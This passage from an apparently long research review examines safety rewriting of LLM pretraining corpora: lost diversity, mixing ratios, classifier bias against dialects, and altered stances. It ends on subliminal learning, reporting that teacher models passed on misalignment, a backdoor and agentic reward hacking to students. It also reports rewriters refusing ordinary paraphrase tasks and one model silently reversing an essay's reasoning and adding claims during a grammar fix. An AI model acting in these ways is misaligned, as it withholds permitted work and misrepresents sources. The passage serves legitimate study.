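Yu and Xiong measured how predictable the originals and the rewrites were, using their perplexity under a model trained on a large amount of real text. The untrained rewriter's output clustered at the predictable end and lacked the long tail of surprising text. The trained rewriter's output came much closer to the originals, but a gap remained. They suggest that text from a model may have built-in characteristics that narrow its variety. Even a rewriter that almost never changes the subject therefore loses some of the unusual wording.

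When a developer rewrites each document many times, the rewrites can vary in style but keep returning to the same topics. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that this happened with existing methods because the model chose what to focus on. The remedy, Focal Rewriting, gives the model a particular topic for each new version. This improved accuracy when the synthetic text was more than 100 times as long as the original.

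Rewriting can also make phrasing repetitive, which a check on topics won't reveal. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* describes an experiment in which small models turned web pages into maths problems with solutions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 115 began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. Qwen 3 followed the instructions better. All its outputs had a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Yet across four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.6, against 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's. The paper attributes this to "template collapse", in which the rewriter's consistency makes the training data repetitive. That is plausible, but SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, which could account for some of its lead.

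Compression is one way to look for such repetition across a whole corpus. Compressors shrink files by finding recurring patterns, so a repetitive corpus compresses better than a varied one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, reports that, when measured with a purpose-built compressor, its final synthetic data closely followed the trend for natural web text and code. The team based its synthetic text on documents retrieved from an index of 994 million web pages. The result shows that large synthetic corpora don't have to be repetitive. But a compressor detects repeated strings of text, so a corpus could pass this test and still have a more even tone than the web.

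### What narrower text does to training

A narrower corpus matters to a developer only if it makes the trained model worse. The largest study of this question is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for which a team at Meta and its partners trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. They began with unfiltered web pages and had Mistral-7B rewrite them either as Wikipedia-style articles or as questions and answers. They then trained models on web text, on rewritten text, or on mixtures, and measured the loss on other English text, including books, patents and research papers. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

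Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text, and extrapolation to much larger models predicted worse results for rewritten text alone. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. So rewritten text is a useful addition to real text but a poor replacement for it.

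To find out why, the team counted how often each token occurred in each corpus. Web text had the widest coverage, and rewriting reduced it slightly. Web text was also closest to the test data by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of frequencies. Yet web text alone did not perform best, so coverage can't be all that matters. The team concludes that the trade-off between diversity and quality is more complex.

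Models did badly on tokens that were common in the test data but rare in their training data, such as a Danish word, a Turkish word, and a full stop followed by a blank line. The last of these was rare in the web corpus, so part of the benefit of rewriting may come from tidier paragraphs. No single corpus covered everything, which would help explain why mixtures work well.

The distribution formula suggests another reason. If a share λ of the training text is rewritten, the model learns from

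mix(x) = (1 − λ)p(x) + λq(x),

which can never be smaller than (1 − λ)p(x). Suppose that a model could learn this mixture perfectly. Its loss on a document from the original web would be at most log₂(1/(1 − λ)) bits higher than that of a model that had learned the web perfectly. For λ = 1/3 this is 0.58 bits over the entire document, which is next to nothing. For λ = 1 there is no limit, because q may give no probability at all to some real documents. Actual models are far from perfect learners, and with a third less real text they have fewer chances to learn each rare word. But the calculation shows why keeping some real text protects against the worst losses.

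Faithful rewrites also make better training data. Yu and Xiong studied what happens when a developer runs short of real text and has to repeat it. Their smallest model was less accurate when trained on a small, repeated corpus than on fresh text. Adding rewrites recovered 79% of the lost accuracy with a reward for faithfulness, and 39% without it.

### How much rewritten text to use

The Meta team found that the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was about 30% at every scale they tried. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. These figures are approximate because the detailed search tested no shares between 20% and 50%.

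Later studies give quite different answers. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, mixtures again beat synthetic text alone in all four formats tested, by 2 points out of about 14 for tutorials but only 0.1 for maths problems. Yet the best share of synthetic text was between 60% and 80%. That study scored models by their average on 12 tests, many of which reward question answering, and it rewrote text into formats such as tables and lists of questions. The Meta team instead measured loss on ordinary prose. Training on text laid out like a test may well improve test scores more than it improves a model's predictions of prose.

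On individual tests, the synthetic formats improved reading comprehension and factual knowledge but did worse than a good web corpus on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Adding real web text recovered much of that loss. An average over 12 tests can therefore rise while a model gets worse on tests of knowledge that people seldom write down in an organised way.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best share of synthetic text rises with model size, from about 12.5% at 3 billion parameters to 25% at 6 billion. The best share for the larger model could be higher, because 25% was the most tested. The Meta team, however, found that larger models were slightly less tolerant of rewritten text. The two studies used different synthetic data, so both findings could be right.

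The effect of rewriting also depends on the quality of the source text. Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, rewrote C4, a cleaned English web corpus, in four styles. Models trained on the rewrites alone scored 1.8 to 5.5 points lower than the model trained on the original, while equal mixtures of the two scored up to 1.7 points higher. With FineWeb-Edu, a more carefully filtered corpus, an equal mixture brought no gain. With noisier German, Spanish and Italian web text, training on the rewrites alone beat training on the originals by more than 3 points. Rewriting seems to reduce variety whatever the source, but the benefits seem to outweigh that loss when the source is messy enough.

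### From polish to safety

These teams rewrote text to get clearer prose, better grammar or more useful formats, not to make it safer, so they had asked for some of the narrowing. The Meta team, for example, prompted for an article in the style of Wikipedia whatever the original looked like. A safety rewriter instructed to keep the writer's tone might narrow a corpus less. The one that Tan and colleagues trained left safe passages almost unchanged, so in the style model a is close to 1 for those passages.

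A safety rewriter may narrow the text much more in the passages it does change. When *Safety Pretraining* turns an insult or a rumour into a lesson for middle-school children, hardly any of the original style is left, so a is close to zero and m is the voice of a teacher.

The results on mixing don't carry over easily to safety rewriting either. In the experiments above, the real text came from the same kind of web pages as the rewritten text, so rare styles survived in it. A developer who rewrites for safety replaces the documents that a filter flags as harmful and keeps the rest, so however much real text the corpus contains, none of it comes from the flagged documents. Putting the flagged originals back would restore their variety, but it would also restore the harmful content.

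Filters can also flag some groups' writing more than others'. Toxicity scorers, for example, make more errors on some dialects. Suppose 2% of the documents in a hypothetical corpus are in one dialect. If a filter flags 30% of those and the rewriter turns them all into standard English, the dialect's share falls to 1.4%. The remaining dialect documents would also be the mildest, so the trained model would learn a politer version of the dialect than people use.

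The usual tests might not detect any of this. The Meta team measured loss on 14 kinds of text and a set of Wikipedia articles, which included court opinions and medical papers but no collection of forum posts. A model could become much worse at understanding angry or vulgar users without a noticeable change in its loss on these texts. It might then be worse at moderating abuse, or at recognising that someone who swears a lot is asking for help.

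A developer can measure the narrowing before training. One way is to score a feature such as informality in a sample of source documents and in their rewrites, then fit a straight line that predicts the rewrite's score from the source's. The slope of the line estimates a, the scatter around it estimates t, and m is the score at which the line predicts no change. The line is best fitted to the flagged documents alone, because in a mostly clean corpus the untouched documents will keep the overall slope close to 1 however much rewriting changes the others.

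## Judgements the rewriter adds to the text

A rewriter could preserve every writer's style and still change the claims in a corpus and the judgements about those claims. These changes take five forms. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | Source document | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which text needs rewriting | "Ain't nobody mad at you, fool", said between friends | A version in standard English, while "Nobody is mad at you, silly" stays as it was |
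| Softening or reversing a stance | "The council lied to us about the well." | "Some residents had concerns about the council's communication." |
| Adding a warning or moral comment | A villain in a novel calls the Marlovians thieves | The same line, then a note that stereotypes cause harm |
| Inserting a refusal in place of text | A veteran's account of an ambush | "I can't help with violent content." |
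| Supplying facts | "The well at Tarn went bad in 1911." | "Cholera contaminated the well at Tarn in 1911." |

A reader can find the last four by comparing a rewrite with its source, but can find the first only by looking at which documents the rewriter changed and which it didn't.

### Which text gets rewritten

If a classifier wrongly flags a group's dialect, or its members' use of a slur they have reclaimed, the rewriter receives more of that group's harmless text.

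Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of posts in standard English and 5% of posts in a dialect are harmful, and that the classifier catches 90% of the harmful posts in each. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts in standard English and 10% of those in the dialect. It would then flag 6.4% of the standard posts and 14% of the dialect posts. About 30% of the flagged standard posts would be harmless, compared with 68% of the flagged dialect posts, so most of the dialect text that the rewriter changes wouldn't have needed changing.

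Part of the bias comes from the people who label the training examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the early research, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues of widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect. Sampling also contributes to the bias, because many abusive comments attack minorities. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" therefore occur often in the toxic examples, and classifiers learn to treat them as signs of toxicity.

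Two studies from 2021 found that this bias carries over into language models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model. One method fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments, and the others used a classifier or a second model to steer or filter its output. They measured perplexity on harmless tweets. With one of the steering methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. With another steering method at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

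Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, changed the training corpus, which is closer to the case here than Xu and colleagues' changes to a finished model. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after deleting every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively. Loss rose on text by and about every group, but the rises were uneven, so filtering widened old gaps and created new ones. Loss rose more on African American English than on white-aligned English, and more on sentences about actresses than about male actors. The unfiltered model had predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, yet the Hispanic American text had the largest rise of any ethnic group.

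The same kind of classifier then gave misleading toxicity scores to the filtered model's outputs. Perspective scored some outputs from the most heavily filtered model above 0.5, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay". It also rated the model's continuations of African American English tweets as toxic more often than its continuations of white-aligned tweets, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both.

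A rewritten post usually keeps its subject, so rewriting should do less damage than deletion to what a model learns about a group, but it may do just as much damage to African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they favoured standard English when continuing text written in the dialect. This preference was strongest for double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The test measured continuation, not rewriting, but a model that rewrites text draws its words from the same kind of distribution.

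### Tests on newer classifiers

The bias has persisted beyond the models of 2021. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard English. Its average score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The models' agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly every score for the n-word was negative. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use and almost every hateful one, so it was evidently reacting to the slur alone.

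The test was hard because the annotators had to suppose that the author belonged to the group, which a bare post often doesn't show. But filtering a corpus involves the same difficulty, because scraped text rarely identifies its author. Most of the tested models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

Explaining reclaimed use in the prompt improved some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved most. Its estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones, so the explanation also made it more lenient towards real abuse.

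A biased classifier can do further harm after rewriting if it helps choose among several versions. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites a corpus of hate speech for use in training. The pipeline samples several rewrites of each source and picks the one with the highest weighted sum of non-toxicity, as scored by the classifier Detoxify, and similarity to the source, much like the reward that Yu and colleagues used. With equal weights, a hypothetical rewrite that keeps the source's dialect and scores 0.70 for non-toxicity and 0.95 for similarity would average 0.825. Another that switches to standard English and scores 0.90 and 0.85 would average 0.875. The pipeline would keep the second, even if the first was just as harmless and the classifier misjudged it. This worry is realistic because Detoxify and toxic-bert come from the same developer,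 Unitary.

### Softened, hardened and reversed positions

Developers want some softening, but it becomes a problem when the rewriter removes criticism along with insults. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) gives an example of the wanted kind, in which "You made a mistake" is followed by an insult and the detoxified version removes only the insult.

The scoring rule that Shao and colleagues use can even favour a rewrite that reverses the source's meaning. Suppose a source contains the sentence "Marlovians should not be allowed to vote." A faithful paraphrase keeps the hostile position, so a good classifier will still give it a high toxicity score. Deleting "not" produces a harmless sentence with almost the same words and probably a similar embedding. The rule doesn't check stance, so the reversed sentence could easily score higher than the faithful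 one. The trained model would then learn that the writer supported equal voting rights.

Reversals also happen when nobody has asked for safer text. Abdulhai and colleagues had language models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed, and added that the country should wait until it could enjoy the technology's advantages.

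In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote without one. Fewer than 30 people were heavy users. They also chose to rely on the model, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

Models sometimes drift towards the extremes instead of the middle. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had nine models write arguments from one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", on 112 debate propositions. In a second call, the same model identified each argument's position. No model recovered the original position more than 70% of the time with default settings. GPT-5.4 almost always recovered the two strong positions, but it recovered plain "agree" only 15%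 of the time and plain "disagree" 14%, mostly because it identified mild positions as strong ones. Asking it to check its work and reason for longer raised its overall rate from 59% to 78%.

These models wrote from a label, with no source text to preserve, and some of the errors came from the reading step. Still, the result suggests that the task affects the direction of the change. A model told to argue may strengthen a mild opinion, while one told to detoxify may weaken a strong one. In either case, the corpus loses some of the distinction between people who lean one way and people who are certain.

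### Warnings, refusals and added facts

The lessons in *Safety Pretraining* contain warnings and moral comment by design. How much these affect the trained model depends on how often they occur. If 80% of the documents about lynching explain that racism is wrong, a model that predicts the corpus well will give such an explanation about 80% of the time when it writes about lynching. That may suit a twelve-year-old, but a historian who asks for a summary of a trial record would get the explanation too, unless later training taught the model to distinguish the two readers.

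Refusals can enter a corpus deliberately, as in *Safety Pretraining*, or by accident, when the rewriter's safety training stops it from doing the task. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which presents a dataset of detoxified hate speech, used GPT-4o mini as the rewriter partly because it refused less often than the larger GPT-4o. Some texts still produced a safety response instead of a paraphrase. If a pipeline saved that response as the rewrite, a model trained on the data would learn from a chatbot's apology instead of a forum post.

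A refusal can mean that the task is impossible or only that the rewriter won't attempt it. The paper on ParaDetox, the human-written dataset, also reports toxic sentences that people couldn't make harmless without losing the meaning. A developer would want to know about those sentences and decide separately what to do with them, but a stock refusal looks the same whether the source was a pure insult or a survivor's testimony.

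Added facts are harder to notice because they make a text read better. In the grammar correction described above, Claude Haiku also wrote that tension over self-driving cars would "last until production costs are reduced". The student's passage hadn't mentioned production costs, although the rest of the essay or the expert's comments may have. True additions can also cause problems. Suppose the source for the Tarn example is a diary from 1911, and historians have since established that the cause was cholera. The rewritten sentence is accurate, but the corpus now contains a diary that states a cause nobody in Tarn knew at the time.

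### What a model learns from toxic text

If a rewriter removes all the abuse from a corpus, a model trained on that corpus gets no examples of how people write abuse. Two pretraining experiments suggest that this has a downside, which is consistent with the finding in *Safety Pretraining* that a model trained only on the safest pages was easier to attack.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on corpora that differed in age, sources and filtering. They filtered for toxicity by removing documents whose Perspective score exceeded a threshold, and tried five thresholds. They also used an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned the models to recognise toxic text and to answer questions from about 30 datasets.

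Stronger toxicity filters made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. The inverse filter gave the best recognition on every dataset tested. When the toxicity filter removed about a quarter of the corpus, average performance on general question answering also fell by 2.0%. Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the models had less text to learn from. But a filter for low-quality writing removed a similar amount and raised the average by 1.2%, so it matters which text is removed. One likely reason is that toxicity and quality often occur together. Among the sources analysed, books had the most profanity and sexual content but also scored highly for quality.

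Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan's /pol/, the board whose posts Jiang and colleagues rewrote. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the corpus. Li and colleagues trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

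Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts internally. Suppose that each concept i corresponds to a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the model's activity. They define its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j.

An entanglement value near 1 means the concept shares its direction with another, so suppressing it also disturbs the other. In a toy model, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers using the model's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly better when the training data included 4chan.

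The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes.

| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
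| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model by default, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so weak steering is more practical. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and predicted text better, but on a second set of prompts the strongly steered clean model was less toxic. The benefit on ToxiGen peaked at about 10% 4chan, though a much larger model might not have the same optimum.

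Neither team tested rewritten text. A lesson about racist insults still teaches a model something about them, and that might be enough to provide the benefit. The obvious next experiment would be to train Olmo-1B on the same 4chan posts in three forms: raw, detoxified and turned into lessons. The lessons should provide much of the benefit if it comes from knowing the subject, but not if it comes from training on real abuse.

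### Measuring political and cultural slant

Few studies seem to have directly measured political, cultural or moral slant in corpora rewritten for safety. Most of the evidence comes from editing and ordinary writing. For instance, Abdulhai and colleagues found that models' revisions of students' essays moved towards support for self-driving cars. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, even though many of the students had argued from personal experience. When asked for minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by at least 31%. A rewriter that did the same to training data would turn testimony into general statements, and a reader could no longer tell who was speaking or how they knew.

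The politeness of a text is a poor indicator of its slant. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares online comments from before and after ChatGPT's release, and links language models to comments that are more partisan but less hostile. A toxicity score would measure the drop in hostility but not the rise in partisanship.

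An LLM judge may also mismeasure the slant of rewritten text. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that rewording a political statement without changing its meaning could change a model's judgement of it. Larger models reversed their judgements less often but moved more often towards neutral or uncertain answers. If a judge rates a rewritten corpus as more moderate than the original, the positions may have changed, or only the phrasing. Human labellers who don't know which version they are reading would be more reliable, provided that they don't all share the same politics.

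The slant of a text also doesn't reliably predict the slant of a model trained on it. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on other models' answers to neutral instructions. One model's score for bias about disability rose from 7.7% to 13.9%, and models' bias scores sometimes moved away from those of the model that had written their data. So a developer would need to test the trained model as well as the corpus.

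### Changed framing as the purpose of rewriting

Defenders of safety rewriting can accept most of this and reply that the developer wanted the changed framing. The raw web isn't neutral either, since it over-represents people who post a lot and its abuse falls mostly on groups that are already outnumbered. A developer who trains on it unchanged has also made a choice. Rewriting a copy of a racist pamphlet leaves the original in the library, so the model doesn't need to serve as an archive. Defenders also argue that a model that will talk to millions of people should learn about the pamphlet from a version that explains what is wrong with it.

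This defence works best for threats and plain abuse. It is weaker for historical, literary and minority speech, which the model would then see only in the rewriter's words. A model trained on slave narratives only as retold in lessons for schoolchildren may struggle to interpret an original. It may also miss the irony in a novel with a bigoted narrator, because every bigoted statement in its training data came with a correction. In practice, according to Xu and colleagues, speakers of African American English may have to switch to standard English before software interprets them correctly.

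Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't use reclaimed slurs itself, even where members of the group safely can. Their argument allows a middle position, where the model understands people who use those words but doesn't use them itself. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could leave such language in the corpus and suppress it in the output, at least in a small model. Adding a separate comment beside the source text, as in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, also keeps the original voice.

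Experiments could settle much of the disagreement. Running a pipeline on pairs of harmless posts that differ only in dialect would show whether it rewrites one group's text more often. Members of the relevant communities could judge whether the rewrites keep the writer's position. The missing comparison between models trained on rewritten and annotated corpora could also include a model trained on the raw text, with all three tested on understanding dialect, interpreting historical sources and recognising abuse. If the model trained on rewrites did as well as the others, there would be much less reason to worry about lost voices.

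Other disagreements would remain even then, because test scores can't determine whether a model should comment unprompted on a bigoted narrator, or how much misunderstanding of one group's speech is acceptable in return for less abuse of another group. Test scores also can't determine who should decide whether a word has been reclaimed, since members of a community often disagree about it.

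## Hidden traits passed from the rewriter to the trained model

A reviewer who compares a rewrite with its source can find an added warning or a softened claim, but not a trait passed on through subliminal learning, such as a favourite animal, because the text doesn't mention it. The evidence for subliminal learning comes mostly from fine-tuning small models, and researchers disagree about its cause. But one experiment used faithful paraphrases, which are close to what a safety rewriter produces.

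### A fondness for owls, learned from numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. In a rewriting pipeline, these are the rewriter and the trained model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the main experiment, which goes like this:

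1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before each request) telling it that it loves owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists.
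5. They ask the student many differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

In the original experiment, student models named owls 48 percentage points more often than the model did without this training. Computer code and worked solutions to maths problems also transmitted preferences.

Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to behave badly in general, and the numbers it generated passed on the bad behaviour even after the researchers removed those with negative associations. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, also transferred, as did a tendency to hack when the model acts as an agent. The effect was sensitive to the exact setup, so these results show that such transfer can happen but don't show that it is common.

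### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that copy a teacher's outputs, on whatever subject. It assumes that:

- the teacher and the student start from the same weights, θ₀;
- the teacher gets its trait from one small step of gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error;
- the student then takes one small step of the same kind towards the teacher's outputs.

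The core of the argument is short. Let Δ be the teacher's step, so that its weights become θ₀ + Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes. For a small step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference, its own step is

s = η Jᵀ J Δ,

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. The overlap between the two steps is then

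Δ · s = η |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. To a first approximation, the student moves towards the teacher or, if JΔ is zero, doesn't move at all. And because the teacher's step reduced the error on the task that gave it the trait, the student's step reduces that error too, or leaves it unchanged.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The model's fondness for owls is a, and its output on a number prompt is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. Training a student to copy that output raises both of its weights to 0.05, because they contribute equally to the output. The student therefore ends up with half the teacher's fondness for owls. If the student's fondness for owls depended on a third weight instead, copying the numbers would not affect it. In a real network, the starting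 weights determine which outputs are linked this way.

The theorem assumes a single teacher step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), who derive a related result in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, point out that this is an idealisation, since real training takes many steps. The theorem also gives the direction of the student's movement but not its size. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested the size in small image classifiers, some ordinary and some quantum. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then had a student copy only its outputs on pictures of digits. Two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on practically none of the confusion, while a narrow network of a simpler design passed on about 40% of it.

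The theorem doesn't strictly cover the main owl experiment, because the teacher's trait came from a system prompt and its weights never changed. It also doesn't cover a model pretrained from scratch on rewritten text, because that model starts from random weights rather than the rewriter's.

### Paraphrases from a rewriter told to love dolphins

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a trait could pass through ordinary sentences, rather than numbers, when the rewriter had to preserve their meaning. The rewriter and the trained model were both GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

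Claude 4.5 Sonnet first wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes and software updates. The rewriter's system prompt told it that it loved dolphins, thought about them all the time and should fill its answers with that love. Each request called for a faithful paraphrase and included the line "You are a lens, not a filter". As a control, a neutral rewriter got the same requests without the system prompt.

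The researchers sampled 15 or 16 paraphrases of each sentence. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed any that contained a word from a list of associations, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "sonar". They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 pairs of request and paraphrase from the dolphin-loving rewriter, and another on 10,000 from the neutral one. Each copy went through its data ten times. They then asked each copy 50 questions about favourite animals, 200 times each.

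They did the same for four other animals. For dolphins and eagles, they also ran a harder test using 1,000 sentences that insulted the animal, such as one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how many percentage points more often the trained model named the animal when its data came from the animal-loving rewriter than when it came from the neutral one.

| Rewriter's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
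|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (may be chance) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

A model trained on thousands of insults to dolphins can name dolphins more often than it did before training. Repeated mention of the animal doesn't explain this. The model named dolphins 31.8% of the time before training and 34.4% after training on the neutral rewriter's versions of the same insults, a difference that could be due to chance.

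A more ordinary explanation would be that the rewriter softened the insults and the judge missed it. To test this, the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, rescore samples of the paraphrases. It rejected only 1% to 2% of those the first judge had accepted. Its rejections from the animal-loving rewriters included seven softened or reversed insults to dolphins and two to eagles. In one case, a claim that ecosystems would benefit from reallocating dolphin budgets became a recommendation to redirect funds *towards* dolphins.

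Seven such cases amount to 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases in the sample, or about 30 in a training set of 10,000. That seems too few to explain a rise of 18 points, but the count leaves out any change too slight for both judges to notice. In the paraphrases of unrelated sentences, the dolphin-loving rewriter used "enjoy" and "boost" eight times each and "harmony" six times, while the neutral one used each word once. These differences might reflect a slightly more cheerful tone, but they might equally be chance, since any comparison of thousands of words will turn up some lopsided counts. Gisler and colleagues accept that they can't rule out subtle differences in meaning, and no person checked how faithful the paraphrases were as a whole.

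### What the experiment leaves open

The rewriter and the trained model in the experiment are the same model, which is the case where transfer is most likely. The system prompt also told the rewriter to express its love of the animal in its answers, which no developer would tell a safety rewriter to do. A real rewriter's unwanted traits would come from its own training and might be weaker.

The traits were harmless, and the effect was large for only two of the five animals. The error ranges reflect differences between questions, not between training runs, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

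The experiment also made ten passes over 10,000 pairs, all derived from 1,000 sentences, whereas in pretraining with rewritten text, a model sees most documents only once or a few times. This difference does not necessarily mean that the experiment overestimates the effect. Gisler and colleagues suspect that more varied sentences would have strengthened it, and Feng and colleagues found that, with number data, fresh examples increased transfer much more than repeating old ones did.

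### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

In an early explanation, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. In a hypothetical example, a dolphin-loving rewriter and an eagle-loving one might paraphrase a sentence about a software update identically except for one word, where the first prefers "smoothly" and the second prefers "sharply". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training.

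This shows where the signal is in number data, but not why learning a few odd choices should make a student fond of an animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an answer. They run the model on many prompts, with and without the system prompt about cats, and average the difference in its internal activity:

v = average over prompts x of [h(cat prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)],

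where h is the model's activity at a chosen layer. The result is a steering vector, a direction that shifts the model's behaviour when researchers add it to the activity. They found that this single vector captured most of what the system prompt did. When they removed it while the teacher was writing numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared, even though the system prompt was still in place. Fine-tuning gave the student a closely aligned vector of its own, and reversing the change along that direction removed more than half of the student's new preference.

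In their account, the vector has effects that a reader would recognise, such as talk of cats, and side effects specific to that model, such as slightly different choices of numbers. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the side effects. A student with the same weights can reproduce the side effects by learning the vector, which also makes it fond of cats.

Blank and colleagues also reproduced the paraphrase effect in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They prompted it to love tigers, had it paraphrase a public set of instructions and answers, and filtered the results strictly. A copy of Llama trained on the paraphrases named tigers more often, and a single vector again carried the effect. Other researchers can inspect every step because Llama is an open model, whereas OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the fine-tuning service that Gisler and colleagues used.

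The two explanations are compatible, since one is about where the signal is in the text and the other is about what changes in the model, but neither is complete. Blank and colleagues couldn't account for the whole effect in Qwen2.5-7B, their main model, and their results were less clear when they trained for ten passes instead of two. They also found that the animals whose vectors steered a model well were the ones whose preferences passed to students. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied much smaller models and could no longer detect that link once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

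Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies alone can carry much of the signal. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then generated random lists that matched only those frequencies. The random lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, an open family built for research, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another open family. If the same were true of words, a rewriter might pass on a trait by changing how often common words appear, which every rewriter does to some extent.

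### An artifact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of a popular shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix W₀:

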